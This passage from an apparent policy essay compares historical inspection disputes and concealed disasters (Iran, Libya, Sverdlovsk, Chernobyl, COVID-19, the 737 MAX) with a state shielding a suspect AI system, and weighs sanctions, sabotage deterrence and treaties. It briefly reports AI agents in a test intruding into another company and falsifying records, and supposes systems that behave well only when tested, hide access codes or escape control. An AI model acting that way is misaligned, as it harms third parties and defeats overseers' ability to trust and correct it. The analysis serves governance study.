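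The safety argument is strongest for the bombed sites. Iran's enemies could use an accurate account of where the surviving uranium is to decide where to strike next. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue more generally that the access needed to prove a state's compliance may also expose it to attack. But 13 of Iran's 22 declared facilities escaped the strikes of June 2025, and inspectors could visit only the Bushehr nuclear power station in the period covered by the June report. They still had no access anywhere else in November, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Iran's closure of the undamaged sites looks more like a bargaining position than a safety measure.

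In June 2026 President Trump and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a memorandum that envisaged a final deal in which enriched uranium would be diluted inside Iran under IAEA supervision. Trump declared the memorandum over three weeks later, according to the Persian text of a November IAEA report posted on the Iranian news site Tabnak. On 9 September the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council. An analyst quoted in Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026) called the referral "an exercise in futility". The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) considers Security Council action unlikely because Russia and China, which both have vetoes, opposed the referral.

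Iran's position then hardened. In November a deputy foreign minister said that inspectors would not see the damaged sites until the war had permanently ended and Iran's conditions were met, according to the Arabic newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat. Iran's envoy in Vienna said that inspections would never return to their earlier level, the Indonesian newspaper JawaPos reported. On 29 November the head of Iran's nuclear organisation said the agency could not demand inspections of attacked facilities while it refused to condemn the attacks, according to Republic World's *Iran Sets Condition For IAEA Nuclear Inspections* (2026). Members of parliament have registered bills to leave the NPT. The chairman of the parliament's security committee said that it could pass them quickly if the leadership so decided, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant.

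The strikes destroyed or badly damaged Iran's three enrichment plants, which decades of inspections had not done, and Grossi said in the autumn that he saw no sign of Iran rebuilding the damaged facilities. But because of the strikes, inspectors also lost most of their knowledge of the programme. The IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60% before the strikes, and had verified all but eight kilograms of it. Enriched further, this would be enough for ten nuclear weapons by the agency's measure, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. The agency can no longer say how much is left or where it is. It has not concluded that Iran diverted any of it to weapons, but it cannot rule that out.

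An attack on A's data centres could go wrong in the same way. It might destroy the computers but leave A with hidden copies of the system and a convincing reason never to admit an inspector.

### South Africa and Libya give up their programmes

South Africa secretly built six nuclear bombs during the apartheid years. President F. W. de Klerk decided to scrap them soon after he took office in 1989, and technicians had dismantled them by the time the country joined the NPT in July 1991. De Klerk did not admit that they had existed until March 1993. The government then opened its former weapons sites and production records to the IAEA. Inspectors compared the amount of uranium the plants had made with what remained, and found no sign that any was missing.

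No foreign government offered de Klerk anything specific in return for giving up the bombs. The United States lifted its main economic sanctions on the day South Africa joined the treaty, but the conditions for lifting them concerned apartheid and political prisoners. South Africa wanted to end its isolation, and the threat that the bombs were meant to deter had faded as Cuban troops left Angola and the Cold War ended. Some historians add that the white government didn't want to leave nuclear weapons to its successors. South Africa was remarkably open about the programme, but only after it had ended and de Klerk had destroyed the bombs' design documents.

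Libya gave up its programme through a negotiated deal. Muammar Gaddafi's government approached Britain in March 2003, as the invasion of Iraq was about to begin, and secret talks with the British and Americans followed. In October the Americans and their allies intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. In December Gaddafi publicly renounced nuclear and chemical weapons, and the following month American aircraft carried about 25 tons of documents and equipment to Tennessee. The United States lifted most of its sanctions in 2004 and restored full diplomatic relations in 2006. By then Libya had also agreed to compensate the families of those killed in the Lockerbie airliner bombing, so the weapons were part of a wider settlement.

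In 2011 Gaddafi's forces attacked an uprising, NATO intervened with air strikes, and rebels killed him that October. North Korea's foreign ministry had already called the 2003 deal with Libya a tactic for disarming a country before invading it. Iran's leader, Ali Khamenei, mocked Gaddafi for handing his nuclear equipment to the West.

This reading is open to doubt. Libya was years away from a working bomb in 2003, with many of its centrifuges still in crates, and nuclear weapons are of little use against rebels in a government's own cities. The Americans and British had promised Gaddafi better relations but not protection from his own people, and the bargain brought him seven fairly prosperous years. But it would be hard to persuade the North Korean or Iranian government that NATO would have bombed a nuclear-armed Libya. Other governments now see Libya's later fate as a reason to distrust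 any offer that would leave them weaker.

Libya's fate is less relevant to AI if A is a nuclear power, since A would keep its missiles while an AI system was suspended. A might still worry that B and C would provide sanctions relief or technology during a suspension and withdraw them once A had lost its lead.

### The American rejection of the biological weapons protocol

The Biological Weapons Convention has banned such weapons since 1975, but it has no inspectors. In 1995 its members began negotiating a protocol to add them. The 2001 draft would have required states to declare certain laboratories and factories, including some that work on defences against biological attack. It also provided for routine visits and for investigations of suspected violations.

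On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the draft. He argued that it would do little to expose cheats and would put national security and companies' confidential information at risk. The first objection was reasonable, because the same equipment can make vaccines or weapons, and a cheat could clean it before inspectors arrived. Mahley may have had reasons for the second that he could not disclose. That September *The New York Times* reported that American agencies had secretly built a model of a Soviet germ bomb and a small plant for producing germs, and planned to make a more potent form of anthrax. Officials said all of this was for defence, but inspectors would probably have asked about it.

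The talks collapsed. America's European allies had wanted to continue and complained, but no state imposed sanctions. Because the United States had prevented the inspection system from being created, it never had to block inspectors from its laboratories.

This case resembles AI more closely than the nuclear cases do. Private companies own much of the equipment and have trade secrets to protect, the same work can be harmless or dangerous, and inspectors can learn little about its purpose from a brief visit. The case also comes from one of the two countries most likely to host a frontier system.

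### What pressure achieved

| State | How it limited inspectors | Main pressure or inducement | What became of the programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel | Short visits that missed the key plant | Threat to American support, later dropped | Undeclared bomb |
| Iraq | Blocked sites, destroyed records | Sanctions, bombing, invasion | Mostly over by the time of the invasion |
| North Korea | Refused two sites, later left the treaty | Threat of attack, then fuel and reactors | Eight-year freeze, then a bomb |
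| Iran | Closed almost every site | Sanctions, air strikes, talks | Plants damaged, uranium unaccounted for |
| South Africa | Admitted inspectors after dismantling its bombs, disclosed the bombs later | Isolation, fading threats | Six bombs scrapped |
| Libya | Opened its sites after a secret deal | End of sanctions, diplomatic relations | Given up before it had a bomb |
| United States | Rejected the inspection protocol | Criticism from allies | Defensive research continued |

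Pressure won inspectors access more easily than it ended programmes. Kennedy's letter got American scientists into Dimona, but Israel still built its bomb. Results lasted longest where the government had lost much of its reason to want the weapons, as in South Africa, or expected to gain more by giving up an unfinished programme, as in Libya. Iraq also abandoned its programmes under pressure, but got little credit because it had hidden both the weapons and their destruction.

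A state also seems to give up a weapons programme more easily before it has a working weapon, though South Africa, which gave up finished weapons, is an obvious exception. States may likewise give up an AI system more easily before their militaries rely on it, but there are too few weapons cases to establish this.

### Which lessons carry over to AI

These cases are famous because the states resisted. The IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification visits a year, and hardly anyone writes about those that go smoothly. The political scientist Nicholas Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argues that the threat of American sanctions worked mostly by deterring states from ever starting a weapons programme. Those that started one anyway were mostly the states that sanctions could hurt least. States that back down quietly also get less attention. Under American pressure,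 South Korea gave up its plan to buy a French plant for separating plutonium in the 1970s, and Taiwan closed a research reactor in 1988. A list of well-known refusals therefore exaggerates how often governments refuse. But South Korea and Taiwan depended on the United States for their defence, and neither the United States nor China depends on another country in that way.

The most important difference between AI and these weapons is that an AI system can act against its owner, which makes shielding less likely. Eshkol already knew what was happening at Dimona, so he would have learned nothing from an honest inspection. A's officials may not know whether their system is misaligned, and B's records could help them find out before it harms A. If they think the danger is real, they have a reason to cooperate that Israel and Iran never had.

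An AI system would be easier to steal than the reactor at Dimona, because anyone who obtained the model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that make the model work) could take the whole system away on a few drives. A would therefore have more to lose from a dishonest inspector, though managed access could reduce that risk. Because weights are easy to copy, a promised shutdown is also hard to verify. Inspectors in South Africa could compare the uranium on hand with the production records, but there is no similar way to count copies of a file. A could announce a shutdown and keep a copy, and B and C might not believe the announcement even if A had kept none.

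State A can stop an AI system without losing it. Libya could not easily have recovered its centrifuges from Tennessee, whereas A could store the system's weights and start it again three months later. This makes a temporary suspension easier to accept than disarmament, although A would still lose time to its rivals.

Private ownership probably makes shielding harder to keep up. Governments ran these nuclear programmes themselves, so admitting to cheating would have meant admitting their own guilt. A can blame the developer, order it to stop and present itself as a responsible regulator. Developers also have employees who may talk to journalists, customers in B and C, and sometimes their own reasons to invite outsiders in, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face intrusion. But a company that expects an inspection to reduce its revenue will lobby against it, and the American objection of 2001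 shows how readily a government can cite companies' secrets alongside its own.

The balance of power strongly favours shielding. The United States led or supported the pressure on Israel, Iraq, North Korea, Iran and Libya, and it could offer oil, send bombers or threaten to withhold jets. If it were the host state, B and C would have to do without their strongest partner. China's trading partners would be reluctant to sanction such a large economy, and both China and the United States could use their vetoes in the Security Council. Compared with the nuclear cases, a government would probably be less keen to keep an AI system it suspected, but the United States or China could probably keep one more easily.

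## Dangerous technologies that states concealed at their own cost

A misaligned AI system might harm the state that runs it, so past cases in which a technology endangered a government's own people are relevant. The Soviet Union concealed an anthrax leak and a flaw in its nuclear reactors, and China has withheld data about the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. By comparison, the American government had no weapons secret to protect in the case of the Boeing 737 MAX airliner. It at first declined to ground the aircraft after the second crash, but did so within days.

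### The anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk

In April and May 1979, dozens of people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk died of anthrax, a bacterial disease that people usually catch from livestock. Soviet officials said the victims had eaten contaminated meat. Two Soviet physicians repeated this explanation on a visit to the United States in 1988 and reported 96 cases and 64 deaths. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson and several colleagues heard them and thought the account plausible but wanted more evidence.

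The account was false. In *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994) traced the outbreak to Compound 19, a military microbiology facility in the city. They visited in 1992 and 1993. Local medical officials told them that the KGB, the Soviet security service, had confiscated the hospital records. They relied instead on a government list of the dead, gravestones, interviews with families and pathologists' notes from 42 autopsies.

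They then mapped where 66 patients had probably been during the first week of April. Sixty fell within a narrow strip about 4 kilometres long, running south from Compound 19 to the edge of the city. Livestock had died of anthrax in six villages further along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away. Airport records showed that the wind blew along this line for most of Monday 2 April but rarely during the rest of the month. Five victims who lived and worked elsewhere had attended army reserve classes inside the strip, and those classes began on 2 April.

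The study lists 66 deaths, but *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* notes that witnesses put the toll at about 105. It attributes the leak to staff removing a clogged exhaust filter and not replacing it, while Meselson and colleagues left the cause open. Ken Alibek, a former senior official in the Soviet biological weapons programme who did not witness the events himself, wrote in a 1999 memoir that a worker noticed the missing filter within hours, but that the officers who heard about it told neither the city nor the defence ministry in Moscow.

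If he was right, more people probably died because of the silence. The first dated death in the study's table came on 8 April, six days after the leak, and antibiotics can prevent inhaled anthrax if people take them early enough. Doctors confirmed anthrax on 11 April, and at least 41 of the 66 victims died after that day. Medical teams gave antibiotics to patients' households, and clinics later vaccinated about 80% of the 59,000 people eligible. But officials also spent effort burning uninspected meat at checkpoints. Fire brigades washed trees and the outsides of buildings where most patients lived. This was an odd precaution against contaminated meat, so somebody may have suspected that the anthrax was airborne.

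The Soviet Union had a strong reason to lie, because it had joined the Biological Weapons Convention and an honest explanation would have drawn attention to a military anthrax facility. Officials at the facility later said they had been developing a vaccine and knew of no leak.

Western newspapers reported the epidemic in early 1980, but Soviet and Russian officials continued to attribute it to natural causes for ten years, according to The Moscow Times. Physicians from Sverdlovsk began to question the meat story in the Russian press in 1990. In May 1992 a newspaper quoted Boris Yeltsin, by then Russia's president, as saying that "the KGB admitted that our military developments were the cause". Yeltsin had been the region's Communist Party chief in 1979. Even then, after his statement, the head of his own committee on biological disarmament doubted that the infection came from the facility.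 The admission came after the Soviet Union collapsed, and no foreign inspector had forced it.

### The RBMK reactor before and after Chernobyl

The RBMK, a Soviet type of nuclear power reactor, had two flaws that made each other worse. The first involved its cooling water, which absorbs some of the neutrons that sustain the chain reaction. Steam absorbs fewer, so when the water boils, the reaction can speed up and boil more water. Physicists measure such changes in units of β, and above +1β the power rises too fast to control. The designers calculated that losing all the water would add about 2β at first and then shut the reactor down. Calculations from 1980 onwards gave about 5β and no shutdown, according to a Soviet commission whose findings appear in the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992).

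The second flaw was in the control rods, which operators lower into the reactor to absorb neutrons and stop the reaction. A length of graphite hung below the absorbing part of most rods. When a rod was fully raised, 1.25 metres of water lay beneath the graphite. As the rod came down, the graphite pushed this water out of the bottom of the reactor, and because graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, the reaction there sped up. An emergency stop lowered all the rods, which took 18 seconds. If the equivalent of only seven rods was already inside the reactor, the stop would speed up the reaction for the first eight seconds.

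Soviet engineers had warnings of both problems. On 30 November 1975 an accident at the first RBMK, near Leningrad, released radioactivity. Officials blamed a manufacturing defect in one fuel channel, but a ministry commission understood that the design was at fault. The Kurchatov Institute, a leading nuclear research centre, called for an additional, faster shutdown system. The authorities built none before 1986, and they did not tell the people in charge of RBMK plants the real cause of the accident.

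They added a rule that operators must shut the reactor down if fewer than the equivalent of 15 rods remained inside it. Staff at Chernobyl thought the rule was meant to help them keep the power even across the reactor, according to an account from the operators' side in Nuclear Engineering International. The staff did not know that breaking it could make the emergency stop dangerous.

Engineers measured the control-rod effect late in 1983, when they started up a reactor at Ignalina in Lithuania and Chernobyl's Unit 4, which later exploded. The project's scientific manager warned that the effect was extremely dangerous. The chief design engineer told the other RBMK plants about it and promised to change the design and to limit how many rods operators could raise fully. He did not change the design, and nobody imposed the limits. The IAEA's safety advisers wrote that "apparently the matter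 was forgotten". Many of those involved seem to have thought that the dangerous conditions would never arise.

On 26 April 1986, staff at the Chernobyl nuclear plant set out to test whether a slowing turbine could still power the cooling pumps. The reactor's power fell unexpectedly, and they raised almost all the control rods to recover it. They then ran the test at 200 megawatts instead of the planned 700. Soon after they triggered the emergency stop, the reactor exploded. The IAEA's advisers think the rods were probably decisive, though they could not be certain what started the surge. They also blame the operators for improvising changes to the test.

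Bodanski (2004) gives 31 prompt deaths and about 30,000 possible cancer deaths. The cancer figure assumes that even very small doses of radiation carry a proportionate risk, and other estimates are far lower. Soviet authorities had to move more than 100,000 people from their homes that year.

The Soviet government announced the Chernobyl accident on 28 April, after a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. That August, Soviet experts told an IAEA meeting in Vienna that the operators were mainly at fault. The Los Angeles Times' *Chernobyl Design Flaws Made Accident Worse, Soviet Report Concedes* shows that they admitted the problem with steam, but they left out the control rods. Foreign analysts then found that steam alone could not easily account for the published power surge. They apparently proposed the rod effect before Soviet experts publicly acknowledged it in 1987.

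The motive for the earlier silence is less clear than at Sverdlovsk. The ministry that ran the Leningrad plant also built the country's nuclear weapons, so secrecy was routine there. The commission's findings suggest that the need for electricity was also a motive. The designers had rejected an emergency system that would quickly shut down the whole reactor in most accidents, because the power grid depended so heavily on these plants.

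### The inquiry into the origins of COVID-19

Chinese leaders seem to have known how serious the new coronavirus was some days before they told the public. The Associated Press reported in 2020 that on 14 January the country's top health official privately called the outbreak the most severe challenge since the SARS epidemic of 2003. Xi Jinping's first public warning came six days later. Once leaders accepted the danger, they acted drastically, sealing off Wuhan on 23 January, but they have been much less open about where the virus came from.

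In June 2025 a panel of 27 experts advising the World Health Organization (WHO) published its *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2* (WHO, 2025). According to the report, China had not shared 508 genetic sequences from patients in January and February 2020, detailed information about animals sold at Wuhan's markets, or records of work and safety conditions at the city's laboratories. In January 2020 Chinese researchers took samples at the Huanan market, where many early patients had worked or shopped, but some of the genetic data became public only in 2023.

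In 2021, staff of the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which studies bat coronaviruses, assured a visiting international team that they followed proper safety procedures, but the team did not inspect those procedures. WHO later asked for audits, interviews and staff health records. The Chinese government refused and proposed investigating laboratories in other countries instead.

China did share some useful evidence. Its scientists published the first full genome of the virus on 11 January 2020, and later tested 43,850 stored blood samples from Wuhan and found no sign of earlier infections. WHO also asked for the source material behind several other governments' reports on a possible laboratory leak, but did not receive it.

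The origin of the virus is a separate question that remains open. The panel found that most published scientific evidence favours transmission from animals to people, either directly from bats or through another species. It lacked the records to confirm or rule out a laboratory accident. It found no scientific evidence that favoured deliberate manipulation over natural evolution. In Nature's *COVID's origins*, 23 of the panel's original members restated the main finding and its limits. Not everyone on the panel agreed. Global News reported that one member resigned and three others asked for their names to be removed from the report.

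CGTN's *China's NHC denies part of WHO panel's assessment on COVID-19 origins* (2025) reports that China's National Health Commission replied that the WHO panel had found nothing new, and complained of "manipulation and influence from certain countries and individuals". The Chinese government may be hiding a laboratory accident or a badly regulated trade in wild animals, or it may be refusing to let foreigners assign blame. The missing records are consistent with all of these explanations, much as Iraq's obstruction was consistent with either hiding weapons or having none.

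China itself has reason to find out where COVID-19 came from. WHO estimates that the pandemic killed at least 20 million people, and if the virus came from animal farms or markets in China, another pandemic could start there. The government may have investigated in private, but the Associated Press found, according to Global News, that it had frozen meaningful domestic efforts to trace the virus.

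Foreign pressure has achieved little. When Australia called for an independent inquiry into the origins of COVID-19 in April 2020, China's ambassador suggested that Chinese consumers might stop buying Australian wine and beef. China imposed heavy duties on Australian barley the following month and later on wine, officially because Australia was selling them too cheaply. A state that asked another for an AI system's logs could face similar retaliation.

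### The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX

A new Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, and another crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 157. In both cases, software that relied on a single sensor received false readings and repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing, which wanted to spare airlines the cost of training pilots in simulators, had left this software out of the pilots' manual. The US Federal Aviation Administration had agreed to the omission, but the officials who approved it did not know that Boeing had made the software more powerful.

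After the first crash, the FAA warned pilots about false sensor readings, and Boeing told airlines about the software. In December 2018, an internal FAA analysis estimated that without a fix the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software, because it judged the risk over a few months acceptable.

China grounded the aircraft on 11 March, the day after the second crash. Britain and the European Union followed on 12 March, while the FAA still said it had no basis for doing so. Canada grounded it on the morning of 13 March, and the United States followed that afternoon.

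The foreign regulators controlled their own airspace, so they could ground the plane there without American permission, and they didn't need to see Boeing's records first. China acted first, during a trade war, so an American official might have dismissed its decision as political. Britain's and Canada's decisions were harder to dismiss that way. Canada and the FAA both cited satellite tracking that showed the two flights had moved in similar ways, so it is unclear how much the FAA was responding to pressure and how much to new information. The decision was also easier because the FAA could reverse a grounding, though this one lasted 20 months.

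The United States grounded the 737 MAX three days after its second crash but more than four months after the first. A ban would also protect B and C less than it protected Canada. Once Canada closed its airspace to the 737 MAX, the aircraft could no longer crash there, but if B bans A's AI system from its market, copies running in A can still break into B's computers over the internet.

### Why danger at home did not end the secrecy

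In several of these cases, someone received the warning but could not or did not act on it. The engineers who measured the control-rod effect could not order design changes, and the operators who could have avoided the danger did not understand it. The early alarm before the Hugging Face intrusion also reached OpenAI's on-call staff, who saw no need to stop the test. A government can act on its own interest in safety only if such a warning reaches someone with the authority to shut the system down.

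Officials who understood the danger often weighed a sure loss against a risk that looked small. Admitting the truth about Compound 19 would have embarrassed the Soviet Union at once, and rebuilding the shutdown system would have cost money and reduced electricity output. In the decision model, such losses and a low estimate of the risk both favour carrying on. The estimate can also fall without good reason. RBMK reactors ran for more than ten years without a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl, and each uneventful year made the conditions for one seem less likely.

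Concealment is easier when harm appears late. Some victims at Sverdlovsk fell ill about six weeks after the leak, when few people would have connected their illness with the wind on the day of the leak. If an AI system copies files or hides access codes, the damage may also appear months later, and in another country.

One-party states can silence doctors and engineers, but democracies have also hidden accidents. After a fire at Britain's Windscale plutonium reactor in 1957, the government admitted the fire within days and stopped farmers in the area from selling milk that might be contaminated. But Prime Minister Harold Macmillan withheld the full report of the inquiry, largely because he feared that publishing it would endanger nuclear cooperation with the United States. The government released it some thirty years later. A free press and independent courts probably make it harder for a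 government to hide an accident than to hide its causes.

A more serious objection is that none of these governments knowingly kept an uncontrolled process running. The anthrax leak ended within a day, China fought the virus while it withheld records of how the outbreak began, and Soviet officials believed their reactors were under control. These cases therefore do not show that State A would keep running an AI system that its officials believed they had lost control of. They better fit a government that stops the system and then hides the logs, which would make B and C safer but keep them from learning what the system had done.

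The objection is weakest for the RBMK, because Soviet officials kept more than a dozen of these reactors running with a flaw that their own engineers had measured. They misjudged the danger, but they could have studied it further and did not. Even after the Chernobyl explosion, the government modified the other reactors and kept them running because it needed the electricity. The plant's last reactor closed in December 2000. A government that depends on a suspect AI system might likewise keep it running and have the developer retrain it. Soviet engineers could check their repairs by measuring how the new rods behaved, but an AI system that recognises a test might behave well only during the test.

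## What could make a government give way

In the decision model, State A stops its suspect system once p, its estimate of the chance of losing control, exceeds (B + qD − C)/L. Here B is the system's benefit, q is the chance that a rival carries on, D is the loss from falling behind, C is foreign pressure and L is the loss if control fails. With the starting values, the threshold is 3.7%. Other states and A's own citizens can change the decision by changing one of these terms or A's estimate of the risk.

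### Sanctions and chip supply

Sanctions raise C only if A can end them by stopping the system. A penalty that A will suffer either way does not affect the comparison. American limits on chip sales to China seem to be that kind of penalty. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened them again, including for overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. Four days later Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Limits that protect a lead would presumably stay in place even if Beijing shut down a suspect system, so they give Beijing no reason to shut one down.

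An offer to relax the limits on chip exports might give Beijing a reason to give way, provided that it wanted the chips. Bessent said that China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the most advanced chip it can buy under licence, because it was trying to build its own. Cutting off the supply of chips would also work slowly, because those already in the shielding state's data centres would go on running the suspect system. The shortage would mainly hold back its successor.

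If the United States were shielding the system, it would also be vulnerable to a boycott. Its AI companies depend on chips made in Taiwan, and the factories there depend on machines from a single Dutch company, ASML. But Taiwan relies on American weapons and the Netherlands relies on its alliance with the United States, so both would be reluctant to join.

Chips may be more useful as part of a trade. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, suggests that a government able to check how buyers use its chips would no longer need to ban sales to whole countries. A government shielding its AI could then gain chips by accepting inspection. But given what happened to Libya's government after it gave up its weapons programmes, it would want to know how easily the seller could stop deliveries again.

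### The threat of sabotage

Rivals could also threaten to wreck the system. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that the great powers are already close to deterring one another this way.

*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a state with sole control of superintelligence could invent weapons fast enough to dominate every other state. Its rivals would be in danger whether it kept control of the system or lost it, so they have a reason to stop the project. They also have the means, because large data centres are easy to find and hard to defend. A state that understands this expects to lose its project before completion, and so has little reason to race for dominance. The paper calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the "mutual assured destruction" of nuclear strategy.

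The attacks would escalate in steps. Spies would first read a developer's messages. Saboteurs might then secretly corrupt its training runs or make its chips fail more often. Open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply would come next, followed by physical strikes and finally threats against targets that have nothing to do with AI. Hendrycks and his co-authors want governments to tell one another about these steps in advance, so that nobody mistakes a cyberattack for the start of a war. They also want data centres built far from cities, and they expect the threat of sabotage to help states demand inspections.

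If rivals fear a controlled superintelligence as much as an uncontrolled one, State A cannot remove the threat by proving that its system is aligned.

The threat also changes A's calculation less than one might expect. Suppose that sabotage would destroy the system with probability s, before A could lose control of it. If the sabotage succeeds, A loses the system's benefit and falls behind, which is what would have happened if it had stopped. A then keeps the system if

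$$(1-s)\,pL + C < (1-s)(B+qD)$$

Without any other pressure (C = 0), the threat of sabotage doesn't change the threshold, because the factor (1 − s) cancels. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND made much the same objection, that halting a programme leaves a state about as badly off as losing it to an attack. With C at 5 and an 80% chance of successful sabotage, however, the threshold falls from 3.7% to 1.7%, because A is now bearing C for only a one-in-five chance of keeping its system.

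Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answer in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that the threat can be useful even against a determined state. It can push that state away from the riskiest methods and make it spend money on defences. If the state still refuses to negotiate, others learn how hostile it is.

Critics doubt that governments could tell when to attack. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) points out that counting chips and data centres misses advances in algorithms, such as those behind DeepSeek's R1 model, which surprised senior American officials in January 2025. China might provoke an attack by stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service, or make a real breakthrough that nobody notices. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where an attack is an unmistakable signal to respond.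 The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025) adds that the argument about inspections is circular. A state needs inspections to know when its rival has crossed the line, but it can demand them only by threatening to attack when the rival crosses it.

Hendrycks and Khoja draw the line at the point where a large fleet of AI systems designs its successors without human help. They think getting from there to superintelligence would probably take months or years, long enough to react. They also argue that deterrence can work with vague limits, since nobody has tested exactly how destructive a cyberattack on the American power grid would have to be to provoke a nuclear response. That example is less reassuring than it sounds, because a training method is much harder to notice than a blackout.

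The RAND political scientist Michael Mazarr worries most about escalation. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he doubts that either power could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. He and his colleagues feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror" in which each side watches the other with near paranoia. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a race to superintelligence would create this tension anyway, and that agreed steps and inspections would reduce it. They compare sabotage to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. The comparison is fair, but inspectors could no longer account for Iran's enriched uranium after the strikes.

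A system like A's is hardest to sabotage if it is hidden or copied. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that burying a data centre could make construction take three to five times as long, and that saboteurs could strike during construction. But MIRI notes that a developer can restore a version saved before the attack, and that attacks on chips spread over many sites would only slow the developer down. In the war games that MIRI describes, the two powers sabotaged each other constantly and neither stopped. Those games were about systems still in training, whereas A's system is finished and its weights fit on a few drives. Hendrycks and Khoja do not address copied weights.

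A government that expects an attack also has Iran's reason for keeping inspectors out, so threatening sabotage could cause the shielding that the requesting states want to prevent.

### Evidence that A's officials would accept

Evidence can raise A's estimate of p, and it can also raise L if it shows that the system endangers A itself. The officials in the earlier example put p at 3%, based on a 60% chance of misalignment and a 5% chance that a misaligned system would escape. The requesting states could raise p above the 3.7% threshold either by proving the misalignment beyond doubt, which would bring p to 5%, or by persuading the officials that the chance of escape is slightly over 6%. Records of a system hiding from its operators may therefore be more useful than another ten examples of cheating at tasks.

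There is no accepted method for turning such records into a probability. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* finds no clear consensus on the best warning signs, and says that detection still depends mostly on developers' own tests and monitoring. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes a graded scale. Level 2 includes isolated incidents in products, level 4 includes strategic concealment and measurable harm, and at level 5 corrective measures no longer work.

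The Hugging Face intrusion is hard to place on this scale. The agents harmed another company and some of them falsified records, which suggests level 4. But they were taking part in a test, and OpenAI could still switch them off. Officials in A and B could rate the intrusion two levels apart. But if A had promised beforehand to suspend any system that reached a certain level, it would at least have to explain why this one had not reached it.

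Hendrycks and his co-authors cite a much stricter standard from before the first atomic test, when the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. The model's threshold is about 12,000 times higher, and they warn that officials in an AI race might accept a risk above 10%. Compton's colleagues could calculate whether the atmosphere would burn, and the test went ahead because their answer was below his limit. A's officials have no such calculation, so evidence from a source they already trust would probably persuade them more than a foreign report. For example, their own testers could use B's records to repeat the intrusion in a simulation.

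### Limits that bind the rival too

In the model, A's threshold fell to 0.9% when its rival would probably stop too, a larger drop than a fourfold increase in foreign pressure produced. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, who also work at MIRI, have drafted a treaty that would limit all the hosts at once, with the United States and China leading a coalition that other countries would join (*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, 2025).

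The draft measures training by the number of arithmetic operations it takes:

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No oversight |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it in writing |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned, apart from exceptions the coalition grants |

The limit for further training of an existing model would be lower, at 10²³. Anyone who owned chips equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to keep them in monitored facilities. The coalition would also restrict research into more powerful methods. If a state openly broke the rules, members would begin with diplomacy and sanctions, and could then disrupt the work by other means.

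The treaty would help with State A's problem only indirectly, because its limits apply to training and A has already trained the system. Scher and colleagues accept that if a dangerous system already exists, governments would also have to control its use, with more intrusive checks. But A would gain some assurance that its rival would not train a better system during the suspension. That assurance matters because Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

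The draft would also allow some shielding. A challenge inspection, modelled on those of the Chemical Weapons Convention, needs the consensus of an executive council that at first consists of the United States and China. If A is one of them, it can block an inspection of itself and veto an order to pause one of its training runs. The two countries may not sign without these powers. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for the agreement does not exist yet.

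Under the "Off Switch" proposal in MIRI's research agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, governments would have less to decide in advance. They would build the technical and legal means to restrict dangerous AI worldwide, and could use them later to halt frontier development. They would need to know where the chips are, have legal power over the people who run them, and be able to confirm a shutdown. A might agree to such preparations before any dispute, while they would not interrupt its work. But the same argument over consent would return when someone wanted to use the switch. The switch would add little to A's existing powers if A had to consent, and if others could use it without A, A would see it as hostile control over its own army's computers. Baker and colleagues suggest that where checking devices can also enforce rules, several parties should have to approve any enforcement.

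### What inspectors could check in State A

Suppose A agrees to suspend its system for three months and lets inspectors confirm the suspension under managed access. They count the chips in the data centre by serial number, and joint cameras at the gates show that none leave. Meters record the building's power use. A's engineers then run tests that both sides chose. The inspectors see the results but never the weights, and they take no data away.

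The inspectors also need to know that the model they test is the one behind the intrusions. A can compute a cryptographic fingerprint of the model, a short code that changes if anyone alters the weights. The inspectors can then compare it with the code for the saved model. This check works only if A recorded the fingerprint before the complaint, or if the logs tie that model to the intrusions. Otherwise A could present a well-behaved substitute from the start.

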